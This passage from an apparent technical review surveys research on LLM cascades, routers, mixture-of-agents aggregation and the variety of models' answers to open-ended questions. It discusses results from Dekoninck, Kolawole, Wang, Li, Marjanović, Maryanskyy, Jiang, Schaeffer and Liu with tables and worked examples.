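Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, extended the analysis to any number of models. At each step, their cascade compares stopping now with continuing to each later model. Each option gets the score

expected quality of the best answer − λ × total cost,

where λ sets how much cost matters. In one of their examples, the cheap model has answered at a cost of 1 and its answer has an estimated quality of 0.3. Calling the next model would cost another 2 and raise the expected quality to 0.6. With λ = 0.1, stopping scores 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and continuing scores 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so the cascade continues. With λ = 1, the scores are −0.7 and −2.4, so it stops.

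A simple threshold on the current answer's quality ignores what later models could add. Dekoninck and colleagues prove that this threshold matches their rule only under restrictive conditions. One is that the estimated quality of later models is the same for every query, which is similar to the case where Jitkrittum and colleagues found confidence to be enough.

They also propose cascade routing, which can call the models in any order and skip some. To test it on RouterBench, they simulated quality estimates by adding random noise to the true scores. The results for eleven models, averaged over a range of budgets, were:

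| Strategy | Little noise | Much noise |
|---|---|---|
| Random mixing of models | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Router | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| Cascade with thresholds | 84.5% | 69.8% |
| Cascade with the best rule | 84.5% | 70.3% |
| Cascade routing | 87.2% | 74.4% |

With noisy estimates, both cascades did slightly worse than random mixing. A good stopping rule therefore can't make up for a bad check.

Software repair allows a better check, because a developer can run tests on the code. Dekoninck and colleagues used the tests from SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software problems, as the check. With ten models, the best rule scored 53.2%, compared with 38.5% for thresholds and 40.5% for random mixing. Since a test result is only pass or fail, a threshold cascade must either accept every answer or accept only answers that pass. In the second case, it runs all ten models on each problem that none of them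 can solve. In practice, a developer won't have the benchmark's hidden tests, so these results are optimistic.

Results were much weaker when the check relied on the probabilities that models assigned to their own words. Cascade routing beat the other strategies by at most 1.2 points. For Google's Gemma models on multiple-choice questions, the threshold cascade scored 54.3%, while random mixing scored 61.7%.

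### When agreement counts as confidence

Another kind of check asks several cheap models and accepts their answer if enough of them agree. Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference*, tested this with three tiers of language models:

| Tier | Models | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B | $0.10–0.30 |
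| 2 | Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 2 72B | $0.80–0.90 |
| 3 | Llama 3.1 405B | $5.00 |

The user receives a tier's most popular answer if it gets a large enough share of the votes. Otherwise the query moves up a tier. The method needs no training, and setting the vote threshold takes only about 100 examples with known answers. On four tasks, including school mathematics and legal texts, it matched the accuracy of FrugalGPT, AutoMix and another cascade at 2 to 25 times lower cost.

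Kolawole and colleagues prove that if the models agree and are wrong on at most a fraction ε of queries, a two-tier cascade's error rate is at most ε above the expensive model's. This fraction is related to the correlation between the models' errors, which they didn't measure.

Shared errors raise that share while making the models look more confident. Suppose three cheap models each get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and the cascade accepts only unanimous answers:

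| Cheap models' errors | Answers accepted | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 52% | 1.5% |
| All three fail together on 10% of questions, otherwise independent | 73% | 14% |
| Identical | 100% | 20% |

As the models become more alike, the cascade calls the expensive model less often and costs less, while more wrong answers reach users. A developer who tracked only cost and agreement would think the system was improving.

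Labeled examples can reveal the problem, but 100 may be too few. If the models agree on a wrong answer to 1% of queries, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no such case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also recommends using trusted examples to identify shared mistakes before relying on a panel's consensus.

The choice of models also matters. Two of the three models in the cheapest tier are Llamas, and Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer share more errors. If two votes out of three meet the threshold, the cascade accepts any answer both Llamas give, even when the third model gives a different one.

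Voting works only when answers can match exactly. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025) describes a version for longer texts, in which several small models write answers and the system compares their meaning. If the answers are similar enough, the user gets one of them. Otherwise, a large model answers. This makes sense for factual questions, where disagreement may signal an error. But if users ask for a bakery name, the small models may disagree because many names would be suitable. The system then discards their varied suggestions and uses one large model's answer instead.

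### Where queries stop

Kolawole and colleagues also recorded where queries stopped in cascades of image classifiers and older, smaller language models. Treating each tier as one model gives the effective number of tiers:

| Task | Tiers | Queries answered by the cheapest tier | Effective number of tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition (ImageNet-1K) | 3 | 52% | 2.6 |
| Sentiment of financial tweets | 2 | 65% | 1.8 |
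| Multiple-choice questions (SWAG) | 2 | 71% | 1.7 |
| Image recognition (CIFAR-10) | 4 | 73% | 1.8 |
| Sentiment of sentences (SST-2) | 2 | 93% | 1.1 |

The weakest models thus gave most of the answers. Even so, the systems in most cases scored one or two points higher in accuracy than single models with similar computing needs. A cascade can let its weakest models answer most queries and still work well, as long as the queries they answer are easy for them.

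A more recent paper, *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), reports on cascades of three models that look for false statements in AI-written text. The strongest model went first. For three types of error, accuracy peaked when that model kept 70–80% of items and passed on the rest. For another type, passing on any items lowered accuracy. These are the best settings in an experiment, so they don't show how commercial cascades divide their traffic.

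Neither Chen and colleagues nor Kolawole and colleagues measured how much the final answers differ in content. The closest to a measure of diversity is FrugalGPT's count of queries that one model gets right and another gets wrong, but this compares the models in the pool, not the answers that users receive.

Cascades can also make different companies fail together, even if their expensive models are unrelated. Suppose two pharmacies both use the cheap model and imperfect check from the earlier example, but different expensive models, and all three models' errors are independent. Both pharmacies accept the cheap model's wrong answers on the same 5% of queries. A patient who asks both therefore gets two wrong answers about 5.2% of the time, compared with 1% if each pharmacy used only its expensive model.

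## Experiments on combining answers from different models

A cascade gives the user one model's answer unchanged. In a mixture of agents, an aggregator combines several drafts into an answer that can be better than any of them or lose what was good in them. Researchers have often tested whether drafts from different models work better than several drafts from one model, and their results conflict.

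### How the layers work

In the default mixture of agents, six models write drafts, the same six write new ones after reading the whole set, and one aggregator merges the results. Wang and colleagues call each of these three rounds a layer, and a system can have more or fewer. If each layer has n models, the input to layer i + 1 is

xᵢ₊₁ = ⊕[Aᵢ,₁(xᵢ), …, Aᵢ,ₙ(xᵢ)] + x₁,

where x₁ is the query, Aᵢ,ⱼ is the j-th model in layer i, ⊕ means pasting the drafts into the merging prompt, and + means joining two texts. The method needs no training, and one model can fill several places in a layer. Its main drawback for users is the wait, because the first word can't appear until every earlier layer has finished.

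The idea came from tests of six models, which all scored higher when they could read other models' answers, even answers worse than their own. The main benchmark was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 realistic requests. A grader based on GPT-4 compares each answer with a fixed GPT-4 answer, and a system's score is the share of comparisons it wins, adjusted so that longer answers have no advantage. The three-layer system scored 65.1%, while GPT-4o, the best single model tested, scored 57.5%.

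To find out whether the variety of models mattered, Wang and colleagues used two layers and changed only the source of the drafts:

| Number of drafts | Each from a different model | All from one model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| 2 | 58.8% | 54.5% |
| 3 | 58.0% | 56.1% |
| 6 | 61.3% | 56.7% |

Replacing one draft with six from different models added 13.5 points. Repeated drafts from one model added 8.9 points, so about a third of the improvement depended on using different models.

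That third depends on which model supplies the repeated drafts. Another of their tests used each model in turn as the only source of drafts, and as the aggregator for all six models' drafts:

| Model | Alone | As aggregator | As only source of drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM 8x22B | 51.3% | 52.9% | 63.8% |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 43.9% | 61.3% | 56.7% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 36.6% | 59.3% | 53.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.4% | 45.0% | 60.6% |
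| Mixtral 8x22B | 30.9% | 48.4% | 54.8% |
| dbrx | – | 41.5% | 55.1% |

Qwen1.5-110B probably wrote the six repeated drafts in the first table, since both scores are 56.7%. When WizardLM wrote the drafts instead, the system scored 63.8%, higher than the 61.3% it scored with six different models. The first paper on mixtures of agents already contained evidence that mixing models wasn't necessary.

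The choice of aggregator, the model that merges the drafts, affected the score even more than the drafts did. With the same six drafts, scores ranged from 41.5% to 61.3% depending on the aggregator. How well a model answered on its own was a poor predictor of how well it merged drafts. WizardLM scored highest of these models on its own but hardly improved when it read all the models' drafts.

### Several drafts from the best model

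*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested a variant called Self-MoA, which uses the same merging prompt as mixture-of-agents but takes all the drafts from the strongest model. On AlpacaEval, six WizardLM drafts merged by Qwen1.5-110B scored 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for drafts from six different models merged by the same aggregator. Self-MoA also matched the original three-layer system with seven model calls instead of thirteen.

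The name is slightly misleading, since this system used one model to draft and another to merge. Li and colleagues also let two highly ranked models merge their own drafts. One improved from 76.7% to 78.5% and the other from 72.4% to 75.0%, much less than the 12.6 points that WizardLM's drafts gained over WizardLM alone. (Models that already score above 70% have less room to improve, so the comparison is only suggestive.)

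They then tried to give mixing a better chance by using three small models with different specialties. Qwen2-7B was best on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, DeepSeek-Coder on CRUX, which asks what short programs do, and Qwen2-Math on MATH, a set of competition problems. Thirteen mixtures combined six drafts in different proportions, with Qwen2-7B as the aggregator:

| System | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
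|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
| Best of the thirteen mixtures | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Six drafts from the best model | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |
| The same, merged by the best model | 69.0% | 52.6% | 69.8% |

On code and mathematics, every mixture did worse than asking the right specialist model once. Even with six drafts from the mathematics specialist, accuracy fell when the weaker Qwen2-7B merged them.

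A developer can use a mixture without knowing what kind of question is coming, but needs to know this to choose the right specialist. Li and colleagues therefore also treated the three tests as one stream of unlabeled questions. Six drafts from DeepSeek-Coder, the best all-round model, averaged 59.7% on this stream. Two of the mixtures did slightly better, at 59.9% and 60.0%, and the other eleven did worse.

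But a router could use the same specialties with one call per question instead of seven. The single-model scores in the table imply that it would average 61.7% if it recognized the three kinds of question and sent each to its specialist. These three tests are easy to tell apart, so this is a favorable case for routing. Still, it shows that blending models' answers can waste differences between the models that a router could use.

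### Measuring how varied the drafts are

Li and colleagues argue that mixing models helps by making the drafts more varied, but it usually also brings in weaker models, which hurts.

To measure variety, they used the Vendi Score, which estimates how many distinct texts a set of drafts contains. It starts from a table K of the similarity between every pair of drafts, where 1 means identical. Dividing K by the number of drafts n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ add up to 1. The score is

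exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

The eigenvalues work like traffic shares. If six drafts are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If the drafts have nothing in common, each eigenvalue is 1/6 and the score is 6. If three are copies of one text and three are copies of an unrelated text, the score is 2. If every pair has a similarity of 0.8, one eigenvalue is 0.83 and the other five are 0.033, so the six drafts count as about 2.05 distinct drafts.

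Li and colleagues then varied the mixtures and the sampling temperature, which sets how randomly a model picks its words. This gave about 70 sets of drafts per test. For each test, they fitted the equation

t = αq + βd + γ,

where t is the final accuracy, q the average accuracy of the models that wrote the drafts, and d the average Vendi Score. They rescaled q and d so that one unit is one standard deviation.

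| Test | Points gained per unit of quality (α) | Points gained per unit of variety (β) | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.6 | 1.8 | 77% |
| CRUX | 4.5 | 1.4 | 69% |
| MATH | 4.7 | 2.8 | 76% |

When the quality of the drafts was held fixed, more variety among them was associated with higher accuracy on all three tests. Quality had a larger effect than variety, and the best results came from good drafts that varied fairly little.

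The size of the difference partly reflects the choice of models. On CRUX, the three models' own scores range from 28% to 50%, so one standard deviation of quality is a big change. In a pool of closely matched models, quality would vary much less, and variety could account for more of the differences in results. The equation is good evidence that weak drafts make the combined answer worse, but its coefficients don't apply to other pools.

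Averaging the quality of the drafts may also exaggerate the harm from weak ones, because an aggregator can ignore them. On MMLU, the equation explained 88–90% of the variation when the quality measure gave more weight to models closer to the best one. On MATH, the same weighting made the fit slightly worse. Li and colleagues suggest that Qwen2-7B was too weak at mathematics to identify the reliable drafts.

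Mixing did best when the models were about equally good. Alone, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2-7B each scored about 66% on MMLU. When Qwen merged three drafts from each model, the score was 70.7%, between the 69.0% for six Qwen drafts and the 71.3% for six Llama drafts. Mixing could therefore be a reasonable choice for a developer who can't tell in advance which model will write better drafts.

In another test, the system had already merged 30 drafts from Qwen, a few at a time. Adding Llama drafts then raised accuracy by about two points, while adding drafts from DeepSeek-Coder, which was five points weaker on this test, lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

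### Larger pools that lose to their best member

Later experiments used many more models. In *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems*, Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected five answers per question from each of 23 open models, ranging from 2 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of very hard academic questions) and a set of science olympiad problems.

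The researchers chose pools of 3 to 20 models in eight ways. Some methods favored the largest models, the most accurate models, or models from one family. Others favored models that got different questions right or made different mistakes, or combined these criteria with accuracy. In one method, GPT-5 chose the models. Each pool then produced answers through a router, a majority vote, or a judge model that picked the best answer in a tournament.

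Marjanović and colleagues compared each pool with five answers from its best member, combined by the same method, either a vote or a judge's choice. This made the comparison harder for the pools to win, since repeated answers helped the best member a lot. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best model got 29.4% right with one answer, 32.2% with a vote among five and 36.5% when the judge chose among five.

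As the pool grew, an oracle could always do better, but the real systems nearly always did worse. The votes and the judge lost accuracy faster than the router. Most of the deliberately chosen pools scored below their best member, and often below randomly chosen pools.

There were a few exceptions. With pools of accurate models, the judge gained about two points on the olympiad problems and less than one point on GPQA-Diamond. A router also gained on the olympiad problems when its pool had fifteen models that got different questions right. The most consistent gains came from single model families, especially Google's Gemma 4.

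Marjanović and colleagues conclude that choosing models within a family works best. However, the Gemma pool contained only two models, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, so its advantage may come from the pool being small and the models evenly matched. A pair of evenly matched models from different companies would have been a useful comparison.

They also looked at which models resemble each other. Accurate models tended to get the same questions right (correlation 0.93), but accuracy was a much weaker guide to whether models gave the same wrong answers (0.38). These correlations compare tables of differences between pairs of models, so 0.93 doesn't mean that 93% of correct answers overlap.

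The high correlation is also partly unavoidable. Two models that are each right on 90 of 100 questions must both be right on at least 80 of them, while two that are each right on 20 may have no correct answers in common. This limits how much combining strong models can help, however differently they were built.

Models from different companies didn't always make different mistakes. For example, DeepSeek-V4 and most Qwen3.5 models gave very similar wrong answers. A model's labeled specialty was also an unreliable guide to its performance. Llama 3.1 8B did better in physics and chemistry than two versions of it that other developers had trained further for those subjects.

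### Mixtures that beat many copies

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The researchers ran three small models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) on seven tests of reasoning and knowledge. Groups of 2 to 16 agents either voted or debated for four rounds. Some groups used one model and others used a mixture, and some gave each agent a different role, such as mathematician or logician.

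The researchers measured the variety of the agents' written reasoning with a number they call K*. Mathematically, it is a Vendi Score in which the similarity between two texts comes from an encoder, like those in trained routers. The results for voting were:

| Group | Best average accuracy on the seven tests | Accuracy on ARC (science exam questions) | K* on ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, same role | 65.5% | 81.3% | 1.20 |
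| One model, varied roles | 66.0% | 81.5% | 1.35 |
| Three models, same role | 71.5% | 83.8% | 1.25 |
| Three models, varied roles | 76.9% | 87.5% | 1.52 |

Two agents with different models and roles scored 67.7%, compared with 65.3% for sixteen copies of one model with the same role. Adding more copies usually stopped helping after about four.

Yang and colleagues argue that accuracy depends on K*, but their results partly contradict this. On ARC, giving one model varied roles increased K* more than using three models did, but raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 2.5 for the three models. Differences in wording seem to have helped less than differences in knowledge or reasoning. A high Vendi Score therefore doesn't guarantee that the drafts differ in useful ways.

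Their theory assumes that each distinct source has a fixed chance α of revealing any missing piece of evidence. After K sources, the expected uncertainty about the answer is at most (1 − α)ᴷ of its initial value. With α = 0.3, three sources leave at most about 34% of the uncertainty. But this bound applies to the information in the drafts, which the final answer may not use. For example, if one of five agents finds the correct proof and the other four agree on a wrong answer, a majority vote discards the proof.

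### Why the results conflict

The results conflict partly because the two groups use different baselines. Yang and colleagues compare mixtures with the average of the three models, while Marjanović and colleagues compare them with the best one. If three models score 75%, 65% and 55%, a mixture that scores 71% is six points above their average but four points below the best model. A developer who can test models in advance would use the best one, so comparing with the best model is more relevant to a real product.

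Gaps in quality between models also matter. Yang and colleagues' three models are similar in size, but some of Marjanović and colleagues' pools were extremely uneven. One selection rule favored models that got different questions right, and its first three picks were DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion parameters), a chemistry model (8 billion) and a Qwen model (2 billion). Such a rule counts weak models as different because they miss so many questions that strong ones get right. In a vote, two weak models can outvote the only good one.

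This can't be the whole explanation, because pools of the most accurate models also did worse than their best member on Humanity's Last Exam. Those models mostly get the same questions right, and their best member improves a lot with repeated attempts.

The difficulty of a task probably matters more than its kind. A majority can correct occasional mistakes, but on an exam where the best model gets 29% right, most voters are usually wrong. Yang and colleagues instead emphasize the kind of task, advising developers to use variety mainly for reasoning and to be more careful on tests of factual recall, citing WinoGrande as an example. Yet in votes among agents from the mixed pool, varied roles raised accuracy on WinoGrande by 9 to 15 points, the largest average gain on any of the seven tests.

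Some of the gains from varied roles may also have little to do with variety. On a formal logic test, groups of GPT-5-mini agents scored 0–6% with identical instructions and 35–55% with varied roles. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the identical instructions probably caused some failure, such as answers in the wrong format, that the varied roles happened to fix.

### Voting, selecting or rewriting

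Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, offer another explanation, which is that variety helps only if the system can recognize the best draft. Let M be the average quality of a team's drafts and O the average quality of the best draft for each query. They model the quality of the final answer as

Q = sO + (1 − s)M,

where s is the skill of the selector: 0 for choosing at random and 1 for always choosing the best draft. If the strongest single model has quality μ, a mixed team beats it only when s is greater than

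s* = (μ − M) / (O − M).

Suppose the strongest model scores 80, the team's drafts average 70 and the best draft for each query averages 90. The selector then needs a skill above 0.5 to beat the strongest model. If better teammates raise the team's average to 78 and the best drafts still average 90, a skill of 0.17 is enough. This fits the finding that mixtures do best with evenly matched models.

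Maryanskyy and colleagues tested the idea on 42 tasks in seven categories. A panel of AI judges compared each system's answers with a single answer from Claude Opus:

| Team | How it produced the final answer | Win rate against one Opus answer |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | Judges selected a draft | 81% |
| Copies of Opus | Judges selected a draft | 51% |
| Different models | Majority vote | 50% |
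| Different models | A model rewrote the drafts | 18% |

Selection beat rewriting on all 42 tasks, and the judges didn't prefer the rewritten answer to the single Opus answer on any of them. In an unplanned comparison, adding the weaker and cheaper Claude Haiku to the team increased the win rate, perhaps because its drafts were occasionally the best and the judges could ignore the rest.

The true advantage of selection is probably smaller than reported, because a system that selects the drafts AI judges rate highly will do well when similar judges score it. When independent judges repeated the evaluation, the main results were in the same direction, but the win rates fell by 53–67%.

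On hard questions with definite answers, drafts from one model can differ enough for a selector to gain from choosing among them, although the theory also assumes they are too alike for that. Marjanović and colleagues raised their best model's score from 29.4% to 36.5% by having a judge choose among that model's answers. The Opus copies did fit the assumption, since independent judges called every comparison between them a tie.

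Drafts from different model families may not be noticeably different. Maryanskyy and colleagues analyzed about 57,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people judge two models' answers side by side. People called 34.9% of comparisons a tie when the models came from the same family, and 28.8% when they came from different families.

The poor result for rewriting conflicts with both earlier papers. Both varied the method of combining drafts, although Maryanskyy and colleagues claim that neither did. Wang and colleagues asked the aggregator to select one of the six drafts, and this did clearly worse than letting it write a new answer. Li and colleagues tried a method that picks the draft most consistent with the others. It scored 53.8% with mixed models and 60.2% with WizardLM drafts, compared with 59.1% and 65.7% for rewriting.

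The strength of the drafts could explain the difference. In 2024, the models in the mixture won at most about half of their comparisons with GPT-4, and each draft may have left out something useful that the aggregator could add. On a more detailed test, Wang and colleagues' system gave more complete and insightful answers than its aggregator alone, though they were slightly wordier. If one draft is already excellent, as an Opus draft may be, rewriting can improve it less and can make it worse. The selector's ability to judge answers also matters, and Qwen1.5-110B may have been poor at this.

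No experiment has tested either explanation directly. A direct test would give the same drafts to a selector and a rewriter built on the same model, then repeat the comparison with stronger drafts and independent judges. So far, the evidence for selection comes mainly from 42 tasks, while the evidence for rewriting comes from larger benchmarks but older models.

### What survives in the final answer

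All these studies score the quality of the final answer, and those that measure variety measure it among the drafts or the models. None measures how much the final answers differ from what the aggregator would have written alone, but some results provide clues.

An aggregator can pass on content that it couldn't have produced itself. Qwen2-7B scored 53.8% on MATH alone, but 68.4% when it merged six drafts from the mathematics specialist. Wang and colleagues also found that final answers shared more phrases with the drafts that the grader preferred, so good drafts influenced the wording more than bad ones.

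Some evidence also suggests that aggregators favor their own work. In an example from Wang and colleagues, Qwen1.5-110B wrote one of six drafts responding to a request to talk about the song "Smooth", then merged them all. The merged answer relied heavily on Qwen's own draft, which the grader had scored at 0.35, but also used facts from WizardLM's draft, which had scored 0.99. The merged answer scored 0.99. This is a single example, but Choi and others (2025), cited by Maryanskyy and colleagues, found more generally that models tend to agree with their own earlier answers. Goel and colleagues' finding that AI graders favor models whose mistakes resemble their own is also consistent with this bias.

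Li and colleagues' results allow a further check, although they don't make this comparison themselves. Qwen2-7B and DeepSeek-Coder are equally good at MATH on their own (53.81% and 53.82%). Some mixtures combined the mathematics specialist's drafts with Qwen2-7B's, and others combined them with DeepSeek-Coder's. Qwen2-7B merged the drafts every time:

| Drafts from the mathematics specialist | Accuracy if Qwen2-7B wrote the rest | Accuracy if DeepSeek-Coder wrote the rest |
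|---|---|---|
| 2 of 6 | 62.9% | 66.5% |
| 3 of 6 | 64.2% | 67.3% |
| 4 of 6 | 66.1% | 67.6% |

Replacing the aggregator's own drafts with equally accurate ones from another model raised accuracy by 1.5 to 3.6 points. On CRUX, the replacement helped even when the new drafts were worse. Combining three drafts from DeepSeek-Coder with three from Qwen2-7B gave 42.9%, the expected score of a draft picked at random from the six. Replacing Qwen2-7B's drafts with three from the mathematics specialist raised the score to 47.0%, although the specialist is weaker at code (27.9% against Qwen2-7B's 36.3%).

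Favoritism would explain this pattern if Qwen2-7B is more likely to accept its own mistakes and so keeps them when it merges the drafts. Alternatively, its own drafts may give it no new information, or the other models' mistakes may be easier to spot or agree with each other less often. Rewording Qwen2-7B's drafts to remove their recognizable style could separate these explanations.

Qwen models also gained more from Llama drafts than from Qwen drafts. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 was weaker than both Qwen models on its own, but the Qwen aggregator scored 60.6% with Llama 3's drafts, compared with 56.7% and 53.3% with drafts from the two Qwen models. On MMLU, six Llama drafts helped Qwen2-7B more than six of its own, although the two models were equally accurate alone.

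This suggests that using different models to draft and to merge can help, even when all the drafts come from one model. But the merging model's skill can matter more. On CRUX, DeepSeek-Coder scored 52.6% when merging its own drafts, while Qwen2-7B scored 50.8% when merging those same drafts.

The method of combining drafts also limits how many models' writing can reach users. If one aggregator writes every final answer, the effective number of models writing for users is 1, however many supplied drafts. A selector passes drafts on unchanged, so with six models the effective number could be as high as 6 over many queries, or as low as 1 if the selector always prefers the same model's style. Neither Marjanović and colleagues nor Maryanskyy and colleagues report how often their judges chose each model, although their systems must have recorded this.

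## Experiments on the variety of answers to open-ended questions

When a question has many good answers, researchers collect many responses to it and compare them, because an accuracy score can't measure whether users receive a variety of those answers.

### How alike different models' answers are

A system that draws on several models gains variety only if those models answer differently from one another. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested this with questions that people had asked chatbots. They built Infinity-Chat, a dataset of about 26,000 questions with no single right answer, and had 25 models each answer 100 of them 50 times.

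The researchers used an encoder to score how similar the answers were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Answers to unrelated questions scored 0.1 to 0.2. When the same model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case, and two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page.

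Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated questions are too easy a comparison. One metaphor may compare time to a river and another to a thief, but both are short texts about time, so an encoder will rate them as similar. They therefore took answers from the original study that gave different ideas in response to the same question. These answers had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the average for the least similar pairs of models.

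Some of the effect remained. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61% in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. But that test compared answers from the same model, so it is better evidence that a single model gives similar answers each time than that different models do.

Another of the original measurements is less striking than it appears. Jiang and colleagues pooled all 1,250 answers to each question, picked out the 50 most similar, and found that they came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own distinctive answers, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that if the answers didn't depend on which model wrote them, the 50 would come from about 22 models. Eight is closer to one than to 22, so the models were still partly distinguishable.

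Counting ideas avoids the problems with similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues asked each of 15 newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 50 times for a metaphor about time, then had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, and the next most common, a sculptor, in 18.4% (some answers offered several metaphors). Among 43 openly available models from the original study, a river appeared in 90.2% of answers.

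Each of the 15 models gave the same number of answers, so the result also shows what would happen if a product split its traffic evenly among them. The product's effective number of models would be 15, but four out of five users would get the river answer.

Time is an unusually repetitive topic. Across twelve topics, including love, travel and food, the most common idea made up an average of 39% of all answers, or 48% of those the labeling model could classify. Prompts to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, lowered the 48% to about 35% but didn't clearly increase the number of distinct ideas.

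Neither paper compares the models with people, who also often describe time as a river. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so it is unclear whether these models offer a narrower range of ideas than people do. Either way, a few popular ideas will probably dominate the answers to some questions even after a developer adds models to a pool.

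### A router trained for variety

Training a router for accuracy and cost does not reward it for preserving variety when several answers are equally good. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a router to choose the model that would give the best range of answers.

Their measure, diversity coverage, rewards a set of answers for being both good and different:

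diversity coverage = (sum of the quality scores of the distinct answers) / (B × highest possible quality score),

where B is the number of answers in the set. For open-ended questions, a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) provides a quality score, which the researchers convert to a scale from 1 to 10. A second model decides whether two answers mean the same thing. If they do, only the first one counts.

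Suppose three models each suggest five bakery names. The highest possible total is 5 × 10 = 50:

| Model's suggestions | Quality of the distinct names | Diversity coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Five different, dull names | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 20/50 = 40% |
| Four different names, one of them repeated | 8, 7, 6, 5 | 26/50 = 52% |
| One excellent name, five times | 10 | 10/50 = 20% |

The measure depends on both models' judgments. In an earlier test, the one that compares meanings agreed with people only 79% of the time.

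The pool contained 18 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families, ranging from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers prompted each model to list as many answers as it could, repeating the request until they had 50 answers per question. They used 1,000 questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and kept 200 for testing.

The best router had a small neural network for each model. Each network used its model's internal representation of the question to estimate how likely that model was to give the best set of answers, and the router picked the model with the highest estimate. The results on the test questions were:

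| Method | Distinct answers out of 50 | Average quality of distinct answers | Diversity coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 42.6 | 2.9 | 23.8% |
| Random model for each question | 27.8 | 3.6 | 18.1% |
| Trained router | 38.1 | 3.5 | 26.3% |
| Oracle | 38.8 | 4.4 | 33.0% |

The trained router beat the best single model by 2.5 percentage points, a statistically significant difference. It gave fewer distinct answers, so its advantage came from their higher quality.

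OLMo 2 1B, one of the smallest models in the pool, had the highest diversity coverage of any single model there. It also scored higher than the five commercial models that Liu and colleagues tested separately. One of these, GPT-5.4, had a coverage of 21.1%. It gave only 27 distinct answers, but they were much better than OLMo's. Diversity coverage can therefore favor a long list of mediocre ideas, while someone who wants a single good bakery name might prefer GPT-5.4.

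Choosing a model at random lowered coverage from 23.8% to 18.1%, which is the average of the 18 models' own scores. Random choice sent many questions to models that were bad at this task, including four Llama models that scored only 10–12%, so the drop doesn't mean that using several models is harmful in itself.

A smaller test combined answers from several models in the same set. Coverage averaged 20.9% with one randomly chosen model and rose to 24.3% when all 18 models contributed to the 50 answers, but the best single model reached 27.1%. The test used only ten questions, but its results fit the experiments on combining answers, where a mixture can score higher than its average member and still score lower than its best.

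The trained router must have used several models, because it beat the best single one. It also took two to three times as long as OLMo 2 1B to answer, because it often chose larger models. By contrast, the accuracy routers on RouterBench hardly improved on a single model, and some apparently sent every query to that model.

These two experiments used different pools, but Liu and colleagues also tested their 18 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On 57% of the questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave the right answer a higher probability than any other model did. The best model overall for variety had the highest coverage on only 19.5% of the WildChat test questions. So even with the same pool, a router has more to gain from spreading its traffic when it is trained for variety than when it is trained for correct answers.

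The router still picked the best model for only 24% of questions and achieved about a quarter of the gain possible with the oracle. Its design would also be hard to use with commercial models, whose developers don't usually reveal internal representations. A version that used the same separate encoder for every model avoided this problem and scored 25.7%.

### New questions and different users

The router did less well on 92 questions from another collection, which included requests such as "Tell me a funny joke." It scored 39.3%, which wasn't significantly different from the 38.6% for OLMo 2 1B. The version with the separate encoder scored 40.7%.

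But OLMo was no longer the best model for these questions. Qwen3-14B alone scored 47.0%, more than any of the trained routers. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the routers, because Liu and colleagues identified Qwen3-14B as the best model only after seeing all the results. Still, a developer who tested the models on some of the new questions might have found that a single model worked better than a router trained on different questions.

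When the best WildChat router split each question's answers evenly between its two highest-rated models, coverage on the new questions rose from 39.3% to 42.2%. On WildChat, coverage rose only from 26.3% to 26.7%.

These scores measure the variety within one long list, but most people who ask for a bakery name don't want fifty and may get only one. The router sends everyone who asks the same question to the same model, so different users get different names only if that model varies its answers.

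In another test, which is closer to this situation, Liu and colleagues asked each model for one answer at a time and repeated the question until they had 50 answers, as if 50 people had asked it. A randomly chosen model gave 13.7 distinct answers on average, while the best single model gave 31.8. A router trained for this task gave 33.1, and its coverage was 19.1%, compared with 18.5% for the best single model.

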